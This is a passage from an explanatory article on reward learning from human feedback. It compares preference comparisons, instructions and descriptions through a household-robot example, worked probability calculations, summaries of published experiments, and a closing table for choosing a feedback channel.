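The spectrum helps in deciding how closely to supervise a learner, for example when exploration could be dangerous, but it is a poor guide to what the learner will remember. An instruction gives the teacher more control over the next action than a description does, yet in the mushroom game instructions were less useful later. Descriptions are also hard to place on the spectrum. For example, "Keep off the rug" doesn't specify an action, but it rules out routes in every room with a rug.

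### What the person must know, and what can go wrong

Comparing two routes only requires the owner to recognise the better result. Instructing the robot requires her to know the right action in its present situation. Describing what matters requires her to know her priorities and put them into words that the robot can connect to its sensors, but it also lets her specify which situations the lesson applies to. With a tip such as "turn left", the robot has to infer this.

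A learner can surpass its teacher more easily when she compares behaviours or describes what she wants than when she tells it which action to take. If the robot discovers a five-step route that avoids the rug, the owner can prefer it to B even though she would never have thought of it. A robot told to keep off the rug can find the same route, but one that always obeys "take B" can't. The limit comes from always obeying, not from the instruction itself, and Torrey and Taylor's students, for instance, took advice and still outscored their teachers. Preferences have a limit too, since the owner can't reward an improvement she doesn't recognise.

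An adviser can warn the learner about dangers it has never met. Sumers and colleagues point out that a speaker can mention poisonous mushrooms when there are none in sight. With comparisons, somebody first has to record or simulate the dangerous behaviour. Even then, the answers may not show how bad it is. If one clip's return is 10 lower than the other's, a rater whose β is 1 will prefer the worse clip about once in 22,000 comparisons. A few hundred answers are therefore too few to distinguish a gap of 10 from a gap of 100, unless the rater also compares the dangerous behaviour with something nearly as bad.

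One wrong comparison among many can do less damage than one wrong piece of general advice. In the earlier fit, eight of ten raters chose B over A. If one of those eight had pressed A by mistake, w₂ would fall from 1.79 to 1.52, and the robot would still choose B. When the raters share a bias, as with sycophancy, the other comparisons don't offset the error. With advice, if the owner says "the rug is fine" when she means the mat, a robot that follows it will drive over every rug. A mistaken "turn left" does less damage if the robot applies it only at that spot.

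### Are both just evidence about one reward?

Jeon and colleagues suggest that a robot can learn from any mixture of signals by multiplying their probabilities, since each signal is evidence about the same reward. The mushroom experiment partly supports this. People's choice of message changed with the horizon much as the theory predicted, and learners that assumed a reward-maximising speaker did better than the one that took messages literally.

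However, the formula can fit almost any signal if the designer can choose the options and the grounding. In the room example, "keep off the rug" implied a ratio of at least 1.5, a ratio of at least 1, or an owner indifferent to delay, depending on those choices. The formula usefully makes the choices explicit, but it can't show which are right. Jeon and colleagues accept that it won't apply to every type of feedback.

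People also choose their words for reasons other than reward. In the mushroom game, the false statement "spotted is +2" would sometimes have led the learner to better choices than the true "spotted is +1". The theory predicted that speakers would exaggerate, but participants almost always told the truth. A learner that expects exaggeration will misread an honest description, which may help explain why pragmatic reasoning slightly reduced the benefit of descriptions.

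Some advice is about the world rather than what the speaker wants. If the owner says "go left" because the door on the right is locked, she reveals nothing about w₁ or w₂. A robot that doesn't know about the door might conclude that she likes the left side of the room. Sumers and colleagues leave such statements about how the environment works to future research.

Other advice is meant as a rule. An owner who says "never go into the nursery" may want the robot to stay out however long the detour. Any finite penalty for entering would be arbitrary, and a long enough detour could outweigh it. Sumers and colleagues suggest that following instructions may be the better approach when what people want depends on earlier events in a way that a reward for the current state and action can't express. For example, such a reward can't express "don't use the same route twice in a row" unless the designer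 adds the last route to the robot's state.

Metz and colleagues note that a true reward function might not exist when people judge by subjective and possibly inconsistent standards, such as taste. If the owner forms one opinion of a route while comparing two clips and another while explaining her judgment, combining the two signals produces an average opinion that she may never have held.

Finally, multiplying the probabilities assumes that the signals are independent once the reward is known. This assumption fails when people choose which signal to give. Jeon and colleagues simulated a person who could correct a robot's path or switch it off in a grid containing lava. When every available correction led through lava, she switched the robot off. A robot that accounted for why she hadn't corrected it learned more about how bad the lava was and made better choices in new grids. But when the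 simulated person picked between the two signals at random, the same reasoning badly misled the robot. Jeon and colleagues conclude that it is safer not to infer anything from the choice of signal when people seem to make that choice poorly.

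## Choosing between preferences and advice, and combining them

Few experiments directly compare different teaching signals, and the broadest one had no human participants. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) used a program to generate six kinds of feedback, then fitted a reward model to each kind and trained policies with those models. They used ten environments: six with simulated bodies that walk, run or swim, one with a robot arm and three with driving tasks.

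| Feedback | What the program supplied |
|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for a segment |
| Comparison | The better of two segments |
| Demonstration | A segment from an expert policy |
| Correction | An expert's better version of a given segment |
| Description | The average reward of a cluster of similar states and actions |
| Descriptive preference | The better of two such clusters |

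Each dataset contained 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps, or 10,000 clusters. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the environments. The two descriptive kinds generally did best, though demonstrations did better in the swimming task. Descriptions were also the most robust to added noise. In three environments, some kinds of feedback led to policies as good as the expert's, but in two others the policies were much worse than ones trained on the true reward.

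The program computed the feedback from the true reward, so these results don't show that people should describe instead of compare. Each description was an exact average for a narrow cluster, and 10,000 of them come close to a table of the reward function. An owner who says "keep off the rug" supplies one statement without a number, and the robot still has to ground it. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting descriptions from people would be difficult. For the same number of labels, exact averages can also carry far more information than comparisons, which provide a single bit each.

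In the experiment's Ant environment, the learned rewards correlated highly with the true reward, yet the policies did poorly. In Humanoid, the correlation was lower but the policies came close to the expert's performance. A developer choosing between feedback channels should therefore compare the trained policies, not just the reward models.

Results from simulated feedback sometimes hold up with real people. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, policies trained on eight people's ratings did only slightly worse than policies trained on simulated ratings. But that test covered only two small simulated tasks, and it used ratings, which are much easier to simulate than descriptions.

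### People who graded and people who suggested

In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues compared evaluation and advice from human teachers. They recruited 20 university students with no machine learning experience to teach a program to play Mountain Car. Ten students graded the car's last action as right or wrong, and the other ten suggested the next one, left or right. The researchers explained the best strategy to everyone beforehand. At each step, the students had about half a second to press a key or do nothing, and they could stop whenever they thought the car had learned or they got tired.

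A follow-up paper, *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), gives the averages:

| | Students who graded | Students who suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Input that matched the best action | 48% | 95% |
| Steps on which they gave input | 27% | 47% |

The students who suggested actions also kept going for longer and gave input on more than twice as many steps in total. The difference in accuracy is far too large to be chance, but the difference in how often they gave input is much less certain. Its p-value was 0.11, and Bignold and colleagues called it significant only after setting the threshold at 0.1146, exactly the p-value of another of their results.

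They suspect that delay explains most of the gap in accuracy. The best action in Mountain Car is usually the same from one step to the next, so a suggestion that arrives a step late is probably still right. A late grade is applied to a different action from the one the grader meant, because an untrained car changes its action almost at random. Graders were also generous, approving 66 percent of the actions they graded. If a car picks at random from three actions and only one is right, a grader who approves two thirds of them without looking will be correct 44 percent of the time, only slightly below the students' 48 percent.

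This is good evidence that suggestions work better than grades in fast tasks where the teacher knows the solution. It is weak evidence about preferences, because a person comparing two recordings can replay them and doesn't have to keep up with the car.

### A noise level for each signal

A designer who wants both channels can multiply their probabilities, as in reward-rational choice. The signals differ in reliability, so each kind k needs its own β:

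P(weights | signals) ∝ P(weights) × product over signals of exp(β_k R(c)) / Σ exp(β_k R(c′))

Suppose the owner calmly compares recordings of routes A and B and picks B. Later, as the robot sets off, she shouts "A!" The robot considers three sets of weights, equally likely at first, and uses β = 1 for the comparison.

| Weights | After the comparison | After the shout, read with β = 1 | After the shout, read with β = 0.2 |
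|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0.5 | 13.6% | 49.4% | 20.2% |
| w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1.5 | 36.9% | 46.6% | 42.8% |
| w₁ = 1, w₂ = 3 | 49.5% | 4.1% | 37.0% |

Route B is better than A under the last two sets of weights. A robot that treats the shout as being as reliable as the comparison gives B a 51 percent chance of being better, while one that treats shouts as unreliable gives it an 80 percent chance.

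*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) estimates β by asking people to pursue a reward that the program already knows. If one route is worth 1 point more than another and the owner calls out the better one 55 percent of the time, her β for shouting is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Ghosal and colleagues tested this method with comparisons, demonstrations and emergency stops, but not with language.

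It is better to underestimate β than to overestimate it. When the owner makes no mistakes, the true weights fit her choices best at any β. But suppose w₂ is 3, so that B is better by 4 points, and she picks A by accident. With β = 1, the true weights give that choice a probability of 1.8 percent, and the robot nearly rules them out. With β = 0.2, the probability is 31 percent, and a few more answers can correct the error.

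Underestimating β also causes problems when the program chooses what to ask. In one simulation, people were very reliable at comparing and very unreliable at demonstrating, and a program that assumed β = 1 for both chose worse questions and learned a worse reward. When people are equally noisy at both and the noise is high, the learner still gets more information from comparisons, because a careless demonstrator can produce any of a huge number of uninformative trajectories, while the designer of a comparison can limit the choice to two informative ones. The same argument probably applies to advice picked from a long list of possible sentences.

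In a study with seven people, Ghosal and colleagues deliberately made the demonstration controls slippery. Fitting β improved what the program learned from demonstrations but not from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the program chose whether to request a demonstration or a comparison. In simulations, fitting β also helped with short-sighted people and with people who noticed only the most intense moments. It did not help with people who overestimated the chance of a good outcome, because their errors were not random. The method also ignores how long each kind of answer takes, which matters a lot if a demonstration takes a minute and a comparison takes four seconds.

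### Averaging separate reward models

A simpler method is to fit one reward model to each kind of feedback and average their outputs. Metz and colleagues tried this with all six kinds, and also tried giving less weight to models with uncertain predictions. In HalfCheetah, a running task, the average matched the best single kind. In Walker2d, it did no better than a typical single kind and sometimes did worse. In their preliminary tests, combining a few selected kinds worked better than combining all six.

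Averaging is a poor way to combine a preference with a rule. If one model scores a step onto the rug at −10 because the owner forbade it, and another scores it at 0 because no comparison involved the rug, the average is −5, which neither signal supports. A model with no evidence about a step should not affect its combined score, but this requires detecting when a model has no evidence, and Metz and colleagues suspect that their uncertainty estimates were badly calibrated.

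### Preferences with reasons attached

A person can also give both signals at once, by choosing a clip and saying why. In the method of Hwang and colleagues, a frozen language model turns the reason into a vector ψ and the task description into a vector θ. A trainable network turns the trajectory into a vector φ, and the reward is φ·θ. The part of φ that lies along the reason is

φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ

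and the remainder is φ⊥. The reward splits in the same way, into φ∥·θ and φ⊥·θ.

Suppose the vectors have two entries, size and colour, and θ is (1, 1). The large red box has φ = (2, 3) and the small blue one has φ = (1, 0), so their rewards are 5 and 1. Size accounts for 1 point of the difference and colour for 3. If the owner says she chose the large red box for its size, ψ is (1, 0). Training then applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the size part alone, which gives her choice a probability of only 73 percent, so training increases the reward difference due to size. It also adds a penalty proportional to 3² for the difference due to colour, which pushes that difference towards zero.

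This strict version suits tasks in which a few reasons keep coming up. A looser version only favors rewards in which the stated reason accounts for more of the difference than everything else does. It is safer when people have several reasons but mention only one. Both versions depend on the language model. If it places "because it was quiet" far from the task description, φ∥·θ will be small even if the owner cares a lot about noise.

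Some newer systems use language and demonstrations for different purposes. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), participants typed corrections to a robot arm's behaviour, such as telling it to keep coffee away from electronics. The corrections changed which features the robot represented, and the robot learned its reward from expert demonstrations. It continued to perform well over a sequence of corrections, while rival methods got worse as they accumulated irrelevant features. The researchers told participants which preference to express, so the study tests how well people can word a correction but not whether they know what they want. Comparisons could replace the demonstrations, so that advice would name the features and preferences would set their weights.

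The robot can also explain what it needs to learn. In the user study of *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), some participants read a sentence naming the feature the robot was unsure about, then answered ten comparisons. In the room example, the robot would tell the owner that it needs to know how much she cares about the rug. That should make her answers more relevant, but it might also make her care more about the rug.

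If the task already has a usable reward, a learned reward can supplement it. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits a reward to preferences and reasons before training, then adds it to the robot's task reward so that the policy also accounts for safety, smoothness and predictability.

### Advice first, comparisons later

Clips of an untrained robot are hard to compare, so a designer might begin with advice and switch to comparisons once the robot is competent. The robot then has to rely less on the advice over time. In *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, the learner always follows new advice and stores it. In the same situation later, it reuses the advice with a probability that starts at 80 percent and falls by 5 percent each episode. With simulated teachers, learners that stored advice did better than those that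 discarded it.

Tips can also carry conditions. If the owner disagrees with a stored tip, the system shows her the situation in which she first gave it and how the present one differs. She then states which difference matters, and the new tip applies only where that condition holds. This addresses the problem of a "turn left" meant for one spot being applied elsewhere.

Switching from advice to preferences can cause a problem if the advice has limited which behavior the owner compares. Suppose she starts by saying "keep off the rug" and the robot obeys. All the clips she later compares show routes B and C, so her answers determine w₁ but provide no information about w₂. When the advice fades, nothing keeps the robot off the rug. The designer can prevent this by keeping the rule in force or by including some rug-crossing clips, simulated if necessary, among the comparisons.

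A fixed order of feedback types is not always best. Ghosal and colleagues criticise the common practice of starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons, because which of the two is more informative depends on how noisy the particular person's feedback is.

### Turning preferences into words

Comparisons can also be a source of advice. A program infers from a set of choices what people prefer, describes this in words and lets people correct the description. Movva and colleagues (2025) first found features in datasets of human judgements and then labelled them.

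Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, use a top-down method. A language model reads pairs of options, such as two films, and writes reasons for choosing each. It condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as "emotional depth", and judges which options score higher on each. For each dimension, the method then finds the direction in a text model's representation that best matches those judgments. A person's preferences are represented by a list of weights θ, one per dimension.

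After each choice, the program shows the person what it would infer about three dimensions. She can keep or delete each inference, or move it along a five-step scale from "prefer to skip" to "love". Her edits average out to a second set of weights, θ̄, and the program minimises

Bradley–Terry loss + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

The middle term is ordinary regularisation, and μ determines how strongly her words pull on the weights fitted to her choices.

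Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this on 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films, with 20 choices each. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on choices not used for fitting.

| What changed | Compared with | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions, choices only | Random dimensions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Keep or delete inferences | Named dimensions, choices only | +4.5 | −0.7 |
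| Move inferences along a scale | Named dimensions, choices only | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Most of the gain came from restricting the model to sensible dimensions, before any edits. Edits helped most after only a few choices, and their advantage shrank as choices accumulated. The gains also depend on μ. The value used in the live sessions was too high, and the researchers found better values afterwards by cross-validation, so a new application would need a pilot study to tune it.

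The descriptions are incomplete. For dilemmas and films, the ten dimensions cover about 15 percent of the variation between options. For chatbot answers, 15 dimensions cover only 6 percent, while the mathematically best set of the same size covers roughly 43 percent. Low coverage can still allow good prediction, since most differences between two films don't affect anyone's choice. On dilemmas and films, the named dimensions predicted choices at least as well as the mathematically best set. But the experiments with people did not include chatbot answers, where developers would most like to know what their data reward.

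People's approval is not a reliable check on accuracy. Film viewers who kept or deleted inferences about their tastes clearly preferred the resulting summary, although their edits had not improved prediction. A developer who lets users edit a preference profile should therefore test the edited version on choices that were not used to create it.

### A decision table

The rows below can conflict. For example, a robot's owner may have hours to make comparisons but also own an irreplaceable rug that the robot could ruin. The potential harm from errors should then take priority, because it limits what the robot can safely try and therefore what she can compare. The rows on how long the learner will act alone and on fast supervision are better supported, by studies with people, than the rows on harmful errors, which rest mainly on argument.

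| Question | Situation | Channel that fits | Why | Warning sign of a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | People know a good result when they see it but can't define it | Preferences | They only have to recognise the better result | Raters contradict their own earlier answers |
| Task | The requirement fits in a sentence | Description | It covers cases that nobody has recorded | The learner obeys the words and defeats their purpose, for instance by never moving |
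| Teacher's skill | Knows the right action at each moment | Instructions | They prevent mistakes before they happen | The learner never does better than the teacher |
| Teacher's skill | Can judge results but not perform the task | Preferences | The learner can find solutions the teacher would not have thought of | Expert checks find faults in the answers that raters prefer |
| Time available | A few minutes | Description, then a few comparisons | Words help most when choices are few | The advice does not improve predictions of held-out choices |
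| Time available | Many hours, spread over training | Comparisons of the policy's latest behaviour | Random mistakes average out, and new faults appear in the clips | The reward score rises but people stop preferring the newer policy |
| Supervision during use | Someone watches and can step in | Instructions, given when the learner announces a mistake | Late or general feedback is less useful than a timely tip | The teacher has to repeat the same correction |
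| Supervision during use | The learner acts alone in new places | Descriptions, with comparisons from varied settings | Lessons about what matters carry over better than lessons about what to do | Behaviour is good in the training room and bad after a small change |
| Cost of error | Small and reversible | Preferences | The learner can try bad behaviour so that people can reject it | Raters see too few bad clips to show how bad they are |
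| Cost of error | Severe or permanent | A rule enforced as a constraint, with preferences among the permitted options | A large enough reward can outweigh any finite penalty | The learner breaks the rule when the detour is long, or the rule makes the task impossible |
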